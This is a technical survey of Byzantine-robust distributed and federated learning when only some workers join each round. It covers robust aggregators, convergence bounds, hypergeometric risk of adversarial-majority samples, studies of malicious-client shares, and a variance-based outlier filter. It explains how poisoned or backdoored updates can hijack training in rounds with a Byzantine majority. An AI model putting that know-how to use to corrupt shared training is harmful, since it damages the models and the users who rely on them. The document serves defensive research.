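# Byzantine-robust distributed learning when only some workers take part in each round

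## The training setup, the adversary and what a convergence guarantee says

Distributed machine learning trains one model on many computers. A central server holds the model, a vector of adjustable numbers called parameters, while other computers, called workers, hold the training data. Each worker calculates how the parameters should change to fit its own data better and reports the result to the server, which combines the reports into one update. In federated learning, the workers are often phones and personal computers, and the raw data never leave them.

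Some workers may send wrong updates, for example because a processor fails, a dataset contains mislabelled examples, or an attacker takes over a device. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, after the "Byzantine generals" problem that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. Byzantine-robust learning is the study of training methods that still reach a good model when a minority of the workers is Byzantine. Most of its theory assumes that every worker reports in every round. But large systems contact only a few workers at a time, and most of those few can be Byzantine even when most workers in the system are honest.

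### One round of training

Training proceeds in synchronous rounds. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the form that most later work follows. In round t:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters x_t.
2. Each honest worker i computes a gradient g_i, the vector pointing in the direction in which its loss rises fastest at x_t. It usually does this on a small random batch of its data, so g_i is a noisy estimate.
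3. Every worker reports a vector. Honest workers send g_i, and Byzantine workers send whatever they like.
4. The server aggregates the reports into one vector with some rule A.
5. The server steps against that vector: x_{t+1} = x_t − γ·A(g_1, …, g_n), where γ is the step size.

With the ordinary average as A, this is distributed stochastic gradient descent, the workhorse of large-scale training.

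The aim is to minimise the average loss of the honest workers alone:

f(x) = (1/(n − B)) · Σ f_i(x), summing over honest workers i

Here n is the number of workers, B the number of Byzantine ones, and f_i the average loss on worker i's data. The sum excludes Byzantine workers because they may have no real data, and counting whatever loss they report would let them change the objective. The server does not know which terms belong in the sum, so nearly every paper assumes that the adversarial fraction δ = B/n is below one half. With half the workers or more, the Byzantine group could imitate an honest population with different data, and the server would have no grounds for preferring one group to the other.

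Under full participation, all n workers take part in every round. Partial participation comes in two versions. In the first, the server draws a fixed number C of workers at random without replacement, as in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024). In the second, it includes each worker independently with probability q, as in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025), so the number of participants varies around qn from round to round. In the full-participation setting of *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), a machine that sends nothing must be faulty. When the server samples workers, it can't infer a fault from a missing message, because most honest workers send nothing in most rounds.

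Many federated systems also reduce communication by using local steps. A worker copies x_t, takes H gradient steps on its own data, and reports its final model minus x_t. The server aggregates these differences, scales the result by a server step size, and adds it to x_t. With H = 1, this is the round described above, up to scaling. With larger H, each report averages over more random batches, which lowers its noise, but honest workers with different data drift further apart before the server aggregates their reports.

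### What the adversary can do

The standard adversary is about as strong as the setting permits. Byzantine workers know the current model, the aggregation rule and the vectors that honest workers are sending in the same round, and they can coordinate. They cannot alter an honest worker's report, and the server is trustworthy. The set of Byzantine workers stays fixed throughout training. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) shows that no algorithm is sure to reach the optimum if different workers can be Byzantine in each round.

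Proofs assume an adversary that sees every honest gradient. Few real attackers can, but a method that withstands this adversary also withstands a broken memory chip. An attack can do damage without looking extreme. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, trained a logistic regression model to recognise handwritten digits on 40 machines. On two of the machines (5%), they replaced every label y with 9 − y, and those machines computed their gradients correctly from the corrupted data. When the server averaged the gradients, the attack reduced test accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. When the server used a median instead, accuracy under the attack was 87.2%.

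### Replacing the average

A small example shows why the average is fragile. Suppose each of five workers reports a single value. Four are honest and send 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, whose mean is 2.0. The fifth sends 1,000. The mean of all five is 201.6, and the median is 2.1. If the attacker sends −18 instead, the mean is exactly −2, and the server takes a step of the same size as the honest one in the opposite direction. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever non-zero weights the server uses, a single Byzantine worker that knows the other reports can make the weighted sum equal any vector it chooses.

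The median of the five stays between 1.9 and 2.1 no matter what the fifth worker sends. Two Byzantine workers out of five cannot push it outside the range of the honest values, but three can set it to any value.

A robust aggregator is a rule with this kind of stability in many dimensions, and the literature makes the idea exact with an inequality. Let x̄ be the mean of the honest inputs and x̂ the output of the rule. Let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between two honest inputs, averaged over all honest pairs. In the version that Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) use in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, the rule is robust if, for some constant c,

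E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c·δ·ρ²

for every δ up to some limit below one half. In the example ρ² is about 0.067 and δ is 0.2, so δρ² is about 0.013. The median's squared error is 0.01, comfortably within the bound at c = 1. The mean's squared error is almost 40,000, and it grows without limit as the attacker's number grows, so no constant c will do.

If there are no Byzantine inputs, or if all honest inputs are identical, the inequality requires the rule to return the honest mean exactly. Otherwise, the permitted error grows with the number of attackers and with the disagreement among honest workers, which can make malicious inputs harder to distinguish from honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that no rule can in general guarantee an error of lower order than δρ², even with unlimited workers.

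When the server samples workers, the inequality applies to the reports it receives, with the Byzantine share of that sample replacing δ. Many rules also need a tolerance b̂, the number of Byzantine inputs to expect, which must be less than half the number of inputs. If the sample includes more than b̂ Byzantine workers, the guarantee does not hold for that round.

Seven rules recur in this literature. The first five produce an output directly, and the last two prepare the inputs for another rule. The descriptions below assume n inputs; with sampling, C replaces n.

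- The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the b̂ largest and b̂ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.
- Krum returns the one input whose summed squared distance to its n − b̂ − 2 closest neighbours is smallest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance (unsquared) to all the inputs.
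- Centered clipping starts from a guess, such as the previous round's aggregate, shortens each input's deviation from that guess to a maximum length, and adds the average of the shortened deviations to the guess.
- Bucketing shuffles the inputs into random groups of s and replaces each group by its average.
- Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces every input by the average of the n − b̂ inputs closest to it, itself included.

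Krum's proof requires n ≥ 2b̂ + 3, and *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) applies that condition to the workers active in a round. If ten workers are active, the server can therefore tolerate at most three Byzantine ones among them, even if thousands of inactive workers are honest.

Several of these rules fail the cδρ² inequality when used alone. Krum is the clearest example because it returns a single input, and a single honest input lies some distance from the honest mean even without an attack, so Krum's error does not go to zero as δ does. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gave a sharper way to compare rules. It bounds the squared error by κ times the variance of the honest inputs about their mean, for every possible choice of the honest set. (The average squared distance between pairs is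 roughly twice that variance, so κ corresponds roughly to 2cδ.) No rule can have κ below B/(n − 2B), which is about 0.33 when a fifth of the inputs are Byzantine, 2 when two fifths are, and goes to infinity as the fraction approaches one half. The trimmed mean matches this lower bound up to a constant factor while δ is well below one half, but Krum and the two medians do not.

Researchers are still working out the exact coefficients. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, a variant that averages several of the inputs with the best Krum scores. Practitioners tend to prefer it to Krum. For 100 inputs, one of them Byzantine, their formulas put the coefficient between 0.98 and about 5.9 for Krum, and between 0.04 and about 1.3 for MultiKrum averaging 99 inputs. The lower bound for any aggregation rule is 0.01. Because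 the ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, the preference for MultiKrum is still based mainly on experiments.

Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing repair the weaker rules by making the inputs more alike. Bucketing into groups of size s cuts the spread of the honest inputs by a factor of s. But one Byzantine input can spoil a whole group, so the Byzantine share can rise by the same factor, and a small sample leaves little room for that increase. With groups of two, for example, two Byzantine inputs among twenty can spoil two of the ten groups.

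The constants in theoretical bounds also matter, and they are often loose. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that centered clipping is robust for δ up to 0.1 with c = 4,000, but did not try to optimise either number. A bound with that constant shows how the error scales but is too loose to predict its size.

### Convex, non-convex, and in between

What a convergence theorem can offer depends on the shape of the loss f. Almost all results assume that f is smooth, which means that its gradient cannot change faster than in proportion to the distance moved:

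‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖

Smoothness makes it safe to trust the gradient over a short step. On top of it, theorems assume one of several shapes.

A function is μ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as steeply as a bowl of curvature μ: f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖². It has a single minimiser x*, so a theorem can bound the distance to it. For gradient descent with the coordinate-wise median, Yin and colleagues obtained, with high probability,

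‖x_T − x*‖ ≤ (1 − μ/(L + μ))^T · ‖x_0 − x*‖ + (2/μ)·Δ

where Δ bounds the error of the aggregated gradient. If L is nine times μ, the starting distance shrinks by a tenth each round and is down to about half a percent after fifty rounds. The Δ term stays where it is. If f is convex but has flat stretches, there may be many minimisers, and the corresponding theorem bounds the excess loss f(x_T) − f(x*) instead.

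Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many valleys and saddle points. Finding the global minimum of such a function is computationally intractable in general, so theorems settle for a point where the gradient is small. The usual statement bounds the average squared gradient over the run:

(1/T) · Σ E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ ε

If the server returns one of the T models picked uniformly at random, as in Allouah and colleagues' method, then ε also bounds the expected squared gradient norm at the returned model. This guarantee is much weaker than closeness to an optimum, because a saddle point or a poor local minimum also satisfies it.

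The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition lies in between. It requires

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ·(f(x) − f*)

where f* is the lowest value of f. In words, the gradient can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum. Every strongly convex function satisfies the condition, and so do some functions with many minimisers, such as least-squares regression with more parameters than data points. Gradient methods then converge at a linear rate, meaning that the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor per round. The condition also gives an exchange rate between two kinds of guarantee: a squared gradient of ε means an excess loss of at most ε/(2μ). When μ is tiny, that can still be a large loss.

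### Two sources of honest disagreement

Honest workers disagree because they look at random batches, and because they own different data. Two constants keep these apart. The gradient noise σ² bounds the variance of one worker's stochastic gradient around its own true gradient:

E‖g_i(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖² ≤ σ²

The heterogeneity ζ² bounds how far the true gradients of honest workers lie, on average, from their common mean:

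(1/(n − B)) · Σ ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ²

If honest workers send raw stochastic gradients, the average squared distance between two of these gradients is at most about 2σ² + 2ζ². Substituting this bound for ρ² in the definition of a robust aggregator gives an error of about 2cδ(σ² + ζ²) per round.

The server's designer can reduce σ² but not ζ². Larger batches lower σ², and so does momentum, a running average of a worker's past gradients. In *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020), raising the batch size lowered the error only until heterogeneity alone determined it.

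Heterogeneity can make robust rules less accurate even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, divided an imbalanced set of digit images among 20 honest workers so that different workers held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The three robust rules had treated the workers with rare digits as outliers. Bucketing in pairs raised the accuracy of these rules to between 93% and 97%.

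The "mimic" attack from the same paper exploits this. Every Byzantine worker copies one honest worker, so no filter can distinguish the copies from the original, and that worker's data get too much weight. With five attackers among 25 workers and data that differed across workers, the geometric median reached 78.9% accuracy. Bucketing raised that to 91.2%, compared with 92.7% for plain averaging, which copes well with this particular attack.

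### Notation

Papers in this field use the same letter for different quantities. The letter K means local steps in one group's work, training rounds in another's, and gradient queries in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The letter b is the number of Byzantine workers in one paper and the batch size in another. The table gives each quantity one symbol.

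| Symbol | Meaning | Other usage |
|---|---|---|
| n, B | All workers; Byzantine workers | Blanchard and colleagues write f for B; Otsuka and colleagues use B for a heterogeneity constant |
| δ = B/n | Adversarial fraction | α in Yin and colleagues |
| C | Workers in a round, if the number is fixed | n̂ in Allouah and colleagues, 2024 |
| q | Chance that a worker joins a round | p in Otsuka and colleagues |
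| p | Chance, in some variance-reduced methods, that a round uses exact local gradients and a larger sample | In Allouah and colleagues, 2024, the chance that no round exceeds the tolerance |
| b̂ | Byzantine inputs per round that the aggregator can withstand | |
| H | Local steps | K in Allouah and colleagues, 2024 |
| T | Rounds | K in Malinovsky and colleagues |
| σ² | Gradient noise | |
| ζ² | Heterogeneity | G² in Allouah and colleagues, 2023 |
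| κ | Robustness coefficient of an aggregator | L/μ in Shi and colleagues |

### The error that stays

A short calculation shows how the aggregator's error in each round turns into a limit on the whole run. Take the simplest case, with full participation, exact local gradients and an aggregator with coefficient κ. Let R_t be the aggregate in round t. For a smooth loss and step size 1/L,

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − (1/2L)·‖∇f(x_t)‖² + (1/2L)·‖R_t − ∇f(x_t)‖²

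The subtracted term is the progress that a perfect gradient step would guarantee, and the added term is the damage from imperfect aggregation. In this setting the mean of the honest reports is exactly ∇f(x_t), and their variance is at most ζ², so the squared error ‖R_t − ∇f(x_t)‖² is at most κζ². Adding up T rounds and rearranging gives

(1/T) · Σ ‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2L·(f(x_0) − f*)/T + κζ²

The first term on the right shrinks toward zero as training goes on, but the second, the residual error, stays the same however many rounds are run. Suppose L = 1, the starting loss is 10 above the minimum, and κζ² = 0.5. After 40 rounds, both terms are 0.5. After 4,000, the first has fallen to 0.005, but the bound is still above 0.5. Allouah and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the single model that their server returns, with a factor of 4 on both terms.

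Noisy gradients add a further term. When workers send momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues bound the average squared gradient, up to a constant factor, by

cδζ² + σ·√((L·F₀/T)·(cδ + 1/n)) + L·F₀/T, with F₀ = f(x_0) − f*

As T grows, every term except cδζ² goes to zero. In the middle term, the part with 1/n shrinks as more workers join but the part with cδ does not, so attackers slow training as well as leaving an error that does not vanish. Shi and colleagues call the part that remains the Byzantine error and the rest the optimisation error. They measure the gradient's norm, whereas most papers measure its square, so their Byzantine error scales with √δ·ζ rather than δζ².

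Some residual error is unavoidable when honest data differ and the only assumption about them is a bound ζ². But Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training converges fully if the honest gradients all vanish at the same point and δ is small relative to how much the gradients differ during training. The gradients vanish at the same point when a model is large enough to fit every worker's data perfectly.

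Under partial participation, the calculation fails because κζ² no longer bounds ‖R_t − ∇f(x_t)‖². The mean gradient of a sample of honest workers differs somewhat from ∇f(x_t), which adds a moderate error. In a Byzantine-majority round, the error is unbounded because the attackers can choose R_t freely, and one such round can increase the loss by more than all the others reduced it.

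## How often a random sample has an adversarial majority

The frequency of Byzantine-majority rounds depends on three numbers: the n workers in the population, the B Byzantine workers among them, and the C workers in each sample. Suppose the server draws its sample uniformly at random without replacement. Every set of C workers is then equally likely, so the chance of getting exactly k Byzantine workers is the share of all possible samples that contain k of them. Write binom(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and X for the number of Byzantine workers in the sample. Then

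P(X = k) = binom(B, k) · binom(n − B, C − k) / binom(n, C)

The numerator is the number of ways to pick k Byzantine workers and fill the remaining places with honest ones, and the denominator is the number of possible samples. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The probability P of a Byzantine majority is the sum of this fraction over every k greater than C/2.

### Twenty workers, four at a time

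With n = 20 workers, of which B = 5 are Byzantine, the server can draw binom(20, 4) = 4,845 different samples of C = 4 workers. Of these, binom(5, 3) · 15 = 150 contain three Byzantine workers and one honest one, and 5 contain only Byzantine workers. The probability of a Byzantine majority is therefore P = 155/4,845, or about 3.2%, even though only a quarter of all workers are Byzantine.

A 3.2% risk is small for one round, but training repeats the draw. If the rounds are independent, the chance that T rounds all escape a Byzantine majority is (1 − P)^T, and the chance of at least one is

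1 − (1 − P)^T

For T = 100, the chance of at least one Byzantine-majority round is about 96%. On average, the first such round comes at round 31, and 100 rounds include about three. For any P above zero, the chance of at least one approaches certainty as T grows.

Counting only strict majorities understates the problem, because no aggregation rule has a guarantee when exactly half of its inputs are Byzantine. Another 1,050 samples contain two Byzantine and two honest workers, which brings the share of rounds without any guarantee to 24.9%. Krum lacks a guarantee even more often, because with four reports its condition n ≥ 2b̂ + 3 allows no Byzantine inputs, and 71.8% of samples contain at least one.

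The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, again with 5 Byzantine workers among 20.

| Sample size C | Strict Byzantine majority | Half or more Byzantine | Strict majority at least once in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | almost certain |
| 2 | 5.3% | 44.7% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 14.0% | almost certain |
| 4 | 3.2% | 24.9% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 99.9% |
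| 6 | 1.4% | 13.1% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 30.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.6% | 0 |

When the server samples one worker per round (C = 1), the probability of a Byzantine majority is δ. The server has nothing to compare that worker's report with, so a median or a trimmed mean can only return the report itself. Within ten rounds, the server has a 94% chance of following a Byzantine worker at least once.

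The probability in the strict-majority column rises from 5.3% at C = 2 to 14.0% at C = 3, because both members of a sample of two must be Byzantine to form a majority, while any two are enough in a sample of three. At C = 10 a strict majority is impossible, since it would take six Byzantine workers and there are only five. In general, an adversarial majority is impossible once C reaches 2B, or 2B + 1 if ties count.

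The same formula applies to any set of workers that the server builds up by unbiased sampling. *FedLNS* (2026), a defence for federated training of language models, keeps a bank of information on the distinct clients it has sampled so far, and models the number of malicious clients in the bank as hypergeometric. Such a bank becomes safer as it grows. In the system of 20, Byzantine workers cannot outnumber honest ones in a bank of ten or more distinct workers, even if each round includes only four.

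### Large populations

When n is very large, removing one worker barely changes the mix of those who remain, and each place in the sample is Byzantine with probability close to δ. The binomial distribution then replaces the hypergeometric:

P(X = k) ≈ binom(C, k) · δ^k · (1 − δ)^(C − k)

For small populations the approximation is poor. It gives 5.1% for the four-from-twenty example, where the exact answer is 3.2%, because each Byzantine worker already in the sample leaves fewer to draw. For populations of thousands it is accurate enough for most purposes, and it gives these strict-majority probabilities per round:

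| Sample size C | δ = 1% | δ = 10% | δ = 20% | δ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.86% | 5.8% | 32% |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.015% | 0.64% | 17% |
| 50 | 10⁻³⁸ | 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7% |

The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for the tails of such distributions, describes how fast the risk falls:

P(X ≥ C/2) ≤ (4δ(1 − δ))^(C/2)

At δ = 10%, each additional worker in the sample multiplies the bound by 0.6. At δ = 40% the multiplier is 0.98, so a much larger sample is needed for the same safety. The appendix of *DROP* (2025) derives the same expression but reverses the inequality, giving one minus that expression as a lower bound on the probability of a malicious majority. This cannot be right, because it would make a malicious majority almost certain when very few clients are malicious. Allouah and colleagues use the bound's decay with sample size to determine how many workers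 a server should sample.

Unlike the system of 20 workers, a system of 34,000 devices, of which 0.1% (34 devices) are Byzantine, will almost never have a Byzantine majority in a random sample of 50 devices. About 95% of rounds contain no Byzantine devices. A majority would need 26 of the 34 in one sample, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. If the share is 0.01%, the whole system has only three Byzantine devices, so a majority is impossible.

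### What one bad round can do

Suppose three of four reports are Byzantine and all three contain the same vector v. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end all return v. Krum with a tolerance of one also returns v, because the identical vectors lie at distance zero from each other. The server's next model is then x_t − γv, so the attackers can set it to any y by choosing v = (x_t − y)/γ. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an aggregator that uses only the current round's reports cannot reliably identify the honest group.

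The length of v matters because it determines how long recovery takes. Take a strongly convex problem in which each honest round cuts the distance to the optimum by a tenth. If the attackers move the model to a distance of one million, it needs about 130 honest rounds to get back within a distance of one. In the system of 20 workers, the next Byzantine majority arrives after 31 rounds on average, so the model rarely has time to recover. Recovery can be even harder for neural networks. The attackers may choose parameters at which the gradient is almost zero, so that honest updates barely change the model, or parameters so large that the arithmetic overflows.

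If the server instead caps the length of the aggregated vector at λ, no round can move the model further than γλ, so the damage a Byzantine majority can do in one round is bounded. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), a thesis, bases its convergence analysis on separating rounds whose sample has enough honest workers for the aggregator's guarantee to hold from rounds whose sample does not. The probability of the first kind is p_G. In the other rounds, Byzantine workers can corrupt the aggregate, but clipping limits the harm. For four workers sampled from 20 and an aggregator that tolerates one Byzantine input, p_G would be 75.1%.

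All of this concerns the worst case. If three of the four workers in a sample merely have bad data, they will send vectors of ordinary length that disagree with one another. The server will take one poor step, which the next round with an honest majority will largely correct. Even deliberate attackers have to exploit the round in which they hold a majority, which is easier if they know who else is in the sample. When a round violates the condition, the proof no longer covers it, but whether training suffers depends on what the Byzantine workers send, how widely the honest workers' vectors spread, and the model's parameters at the time.

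### When few workers turn up

In many systems the server does not control the sample size. Phones lose their connection and satellites pass out of range, so some rounds have very few participants. Maric and Abbas, in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, analyse this case, assuming that each worker joins independently with probability q. They call a round exposed if the Byzantine share of its participants reaches a threshold τ, which depends on the aggregator, and they leave out rounds with no participants. Given k participants, the number of Byzantine workers is hypergeometric, as before, and averaging over k gives the overall risk of exposure.

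The main numerical example has 200 workers, 15% of them Byzantine, and a threshold of 33%. At a participation rate of q = 2%, an average of four workers take part in each round, and the Byzantine share crosses the threshold in more than 21% of rounds. The low threshold accounts for most of that figure, since one Byzantine worker among three is enough to cross it. Byzantine workers form a strict majority in only about 3% of rounds at the same q.

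Maric and Abbas show that the risk need not keep rising as participation falls. Smaller rounds make the Byzantine share more variable, since its variance is roughly δ(1 − δ)/k. But when q is close to zero, nearly every non-empty round has a single participant, who is Byzantine with probability δ, so exposure in the example must fall back towards 15%. Their formula gives about 21% at q = 2%, 24% at q = 1% and 16% at q = 0.1%. Such low participation hardly makes the server safer, however, because in a round with one participant it adopts whatever that worker sends.

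Another simulation trained with the coordinate-wise median while Byzantine workers reversed the sign of their updates. With 30% participation, the squared distance to the correct parameters fell below 10⁻³. With 3% participation, it levelled off near 10⁻² and fluctuated, but it did not diverge, even though rounds with a Byzantine majority recurred throughout the 300 rounds. A sign-reversed update has the same length as an honest one, so this attack is much milder than the worst case, and the simulation does not show that training would withstand attackers who send enormous vectors.

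The paper's simplest remedy is to skip any round with fewer than eight participants. In the simulation this removed the spikes in the error but slowed training considerably, because with 200 workers at 3% participation, about three quarters of rounds have fewer than eight. Waiting until eight updates have accumulated recovered most of the lost speed, though some of those updates are then based on an older model. A Byzantine majority can still occur with either remedy, in about one of every 450 random draws of eight workers from this population.

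The formula 1 − (1 − P)^T assumes independent rounds, which is reasonable if the server draws a fresh random sample each time. If the same satellites are in view for several rounds in a row, one group with an adversarial majority can dominate all of those rounds. An adversary that chooses when to take part can raise the risk further.

### How many workers are Byzantine in practice

The share of Byzantine workers matters as much as the sample size, and researchers disagree widely about what share is realistic. Most of their figures are assumptions they argue for, since none of them reports a count from a live system.

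*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, makes the best-known argument for assuming that few clients are compromised. Earlier work on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy had typically assumed 50 to 100 clients, all present in every round, with 20% to 50% of them compromised. Based on surveys and discussions among practitioners, the paper proposed much lower limits for systems of phones and similar devices: at most 0.1% if the attacker can only corrupt a device's training data, and at most 0.01% if the attacker must break into the device and alter its updates. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so compromising 25% of them would have meant controlling about 250 million phones. Buying physical devices would cost about $25 each, plus the expense of avoiding detection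 and keeping the malicious code up to date. An insider who could corrupt a double-digit percentage of clients would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

Within these limits, even plain averaging did well in the paper's experiments. The largest trained a model to recognise handwritten characters with 34,000 clients, 50 per round, for 500 rounds. For this experiment, the paper's introduction reports that altered updates from 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, but the detailed evaluation puts the loss at about 2 percentage points. With robust aggregators, the loss was below one point for most attacks even when 1% of clients were compromised. Limiting the length of each update worked about as well as the more elaborate rules.

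The result is partly due to sampling, as Shejwalkar and colleagues say, because most rounds include no compromised client. It also depends on how they measure damage. They compare the highest accuracy the model reaches during training with and without the attack. Under plain averaging, as they note, one compromised client is enough to stop all further learning. With three such clients among 34,000, the chance that at least one appears during 500 rounds is about 89%, but a model that reaches good accuracy before then still counts as nearly unharmed. The result is meaningful for a server that can recognise and save its best model, but much less so for one that uses the final model.

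The low limits also assume that the operator can keep fake clients out. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) argues that the literature had mixed up two kinds of attacker. One takes over real devices, which is expensive, and controls less than 1% of the population. This fits well-protected applications such as Gboard and Apple's Siri. The other registers fake clients, many of which can run as phone emulators on a single computer, and may control more than 10%. This is plausible for systems that use insecure third-party software or social networks that already have many fake accounts. At 10%, a server that samples five clients per round will draw an adversarial majority about once every 117 rounds, while a server that samples 50 will almost never draw one.

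Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not settled on a common range for the share of malicious clients. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) tests backdoors, attacks that make a model misbehave only on inputs with a chosen trigger, with 0.1% and 1% of 5,600 clients compromised. For two existing attacks, results differed only modestly between the two shares. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, criticise Shejwalkar and colleagues for testing only small numbers of malicious clients, and compare shares of 10%, 20% and 48% among 50 clients. Raising the share from 10% to 48% lowered average accuracy by 35% under an attack that reverses the sign of updates. But all 50 clients take part in every round of their benchmark. If a server sampled ten of them per round, the 48% case would produce a strict malicious majority in 31% of rounds,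 so a defence that does well in this benchmark could still fail under sampling.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, return to random sampling and recommend testing with 1% to 10% malicious clients. The top of that range is 100 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' highest limit. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they list, only three offer a robust aggregator such as Krum, and most rely on plain averaging or simple variants. On those platforms, one malicious client in a round may be enough for an attack to succeed, whether or not malicious clients are in the majority.

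To show how much sampling restrains an attacker, Chen and colleagues consider a server that draws ten clients out of 100. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 clients to have a 99% probability of getting at least four of the ten in each round. The exact hypergeometric answer is 69, which doesn't change the conclusion. The number is this high mainly because the attacker is required to be nearly certain of success in each round. For an attack that needs only one good opportunity, the relevant figure is the chance of getting at least one over the whole of training. An attacker with only ten of the 100 clients has half or more of the sample in about 0.07% of rounds, which gives a 49% chance of at least one such round in 1,000.

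In the paper's experiments, backdoor attacks became less reliable under what the paper calls practical conditions, although several still worked well on image and text data. The practical and idealised runs both sampled ten of 100 clients but differed in how much the clients' data, devices and connections varied, so the comparison does not isolate the protective effect of sampling. The paper also leaves out its incomplete results for attacks on overall accuracy, which are the attacks closest to the Byzantine setting.

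*XFED* (2026) tests such attacks under sampling, with 10,000 clients, 100 of them in each round, and between 1% and 30% malicious. SignGuard, one of the defences tested, filters updates by their length and the signs of their entries. Its attack-impact score, which measures damage to the global model, rose from 22.47 with 5% malicious clients to 73.22 with 20%, when the model was almost unusable. At a 20% share, the chance of a malicious majority among 100 sampled clients is below one in 100 billion per round, so the attackers almost certainly did this damage without a majority in any round.

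## Outlier filtering on sampled workers: the analysis of Data and Diggavi

The simplest way to prove convergence under partial participation is to assume that no round has a Byzantine majority. Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, made an assumption of this kind. Their analysis was the first to give a useful error bound for Byzantine workers, sampling and local steps together. Data and Diggavi (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*, revised the analysis with a different filter and a looser limit on the number of attackers. As they point out, an earlier method called SLSGD had combined local steps with a trimmed mean, but its error could be as large as the squared diameter of a region containing the optimum and every local model. A server could do as well without ever updating its model.

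### The algorithm

Each round has five steps:

1. The server selects C workers and sends them the current model x. The selection can be arbitrary and need not be random.
2. Each honest worker takes H local steps of size γ, each on a fresh batch of m examples.
3. Each selected worker sends back a model x_i.
4. The server computes g_i = (x − x_i)/γ, which for an honest worker is the sum of its H gradients.
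5. The server filters the C vectors, takes a weighted average ĝ of what remains, and moves to x − γĝ.

Both versions print the subtraction in step 4 the other way round, a slip that would make the server step uphill.

### Finding outliers by their variance

The filter comes from high-dimensional robust statistics, a field that studies how to estimate a mean when some of the data are corrupt. Rules that treat each coordinate separately estimate the mean poorly in high dimensions. Suppose the honest vectors have a variance of one in every direction, and the attackers add one unit to every coordinate of theirs. Each coordinate still looks ordinary, but the Byzantine vectors lie √d from the honest mean, where d is the number of parameters. This distance is 141 for the small network in Data and Diggavi's experiments, which has d = 19,885. The error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow in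 proportion to √d. Discarding long vectors also fails, because attackers can change a vector's direction and keep its length.

The attack is obvious, however, in the direction along which all the coordinates increase together. Honest vectors typically vary by about one unit in that direction, and the Byzantine ones lie 141 units out. More generally, let β be the Byzantine share of the sample, and suppose the Byzantine vectors all lie a distance D from the honest ones. They move the mean by βD, but they also add β(1 − β)D² to the variance along that line. If the server makes sure that the variance is at most 11V in every direction, then

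βD ≤ √(11V·β/(1 − β))

The attackers can therefore move the mean by at most order √(βV), regardless of the number of parameters. Here V bounds the variance of a large group of honest vectors in any direction.

The 2021 version uses a filter that Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues developed:

1. Give each of the C vectors the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the weighted covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction.
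3. Find the direction v of largest variance, the matrix's principal eigenvector. If the variance along v is at most 11V, stop and return the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise, score each vector by its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Multiply each weight by one minus the vector's score divided by the highest score, and go back to step 2.

If the highest score is 100, the vector with that score loses all its weight, one with a score of 90 keeps a tenth of its weight, and one with a score of 1 keeps 99%. Honest vectors lose some weight too, but Byzantine ones lose more. When the honest vectors coincide and the Byzantine ones lie together at a distance, the sum of the Byzantine scores is (1 − β)/β times the sum of the honest scores, where β is the Byzantine share. This ratio is nine when β is 10% and one when β is 50%. Above 50%, the filter mainly removes honest workers. If three of four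 workers send the same distant vector, the honest vector has the highest score and loses all its weight in the first pass.

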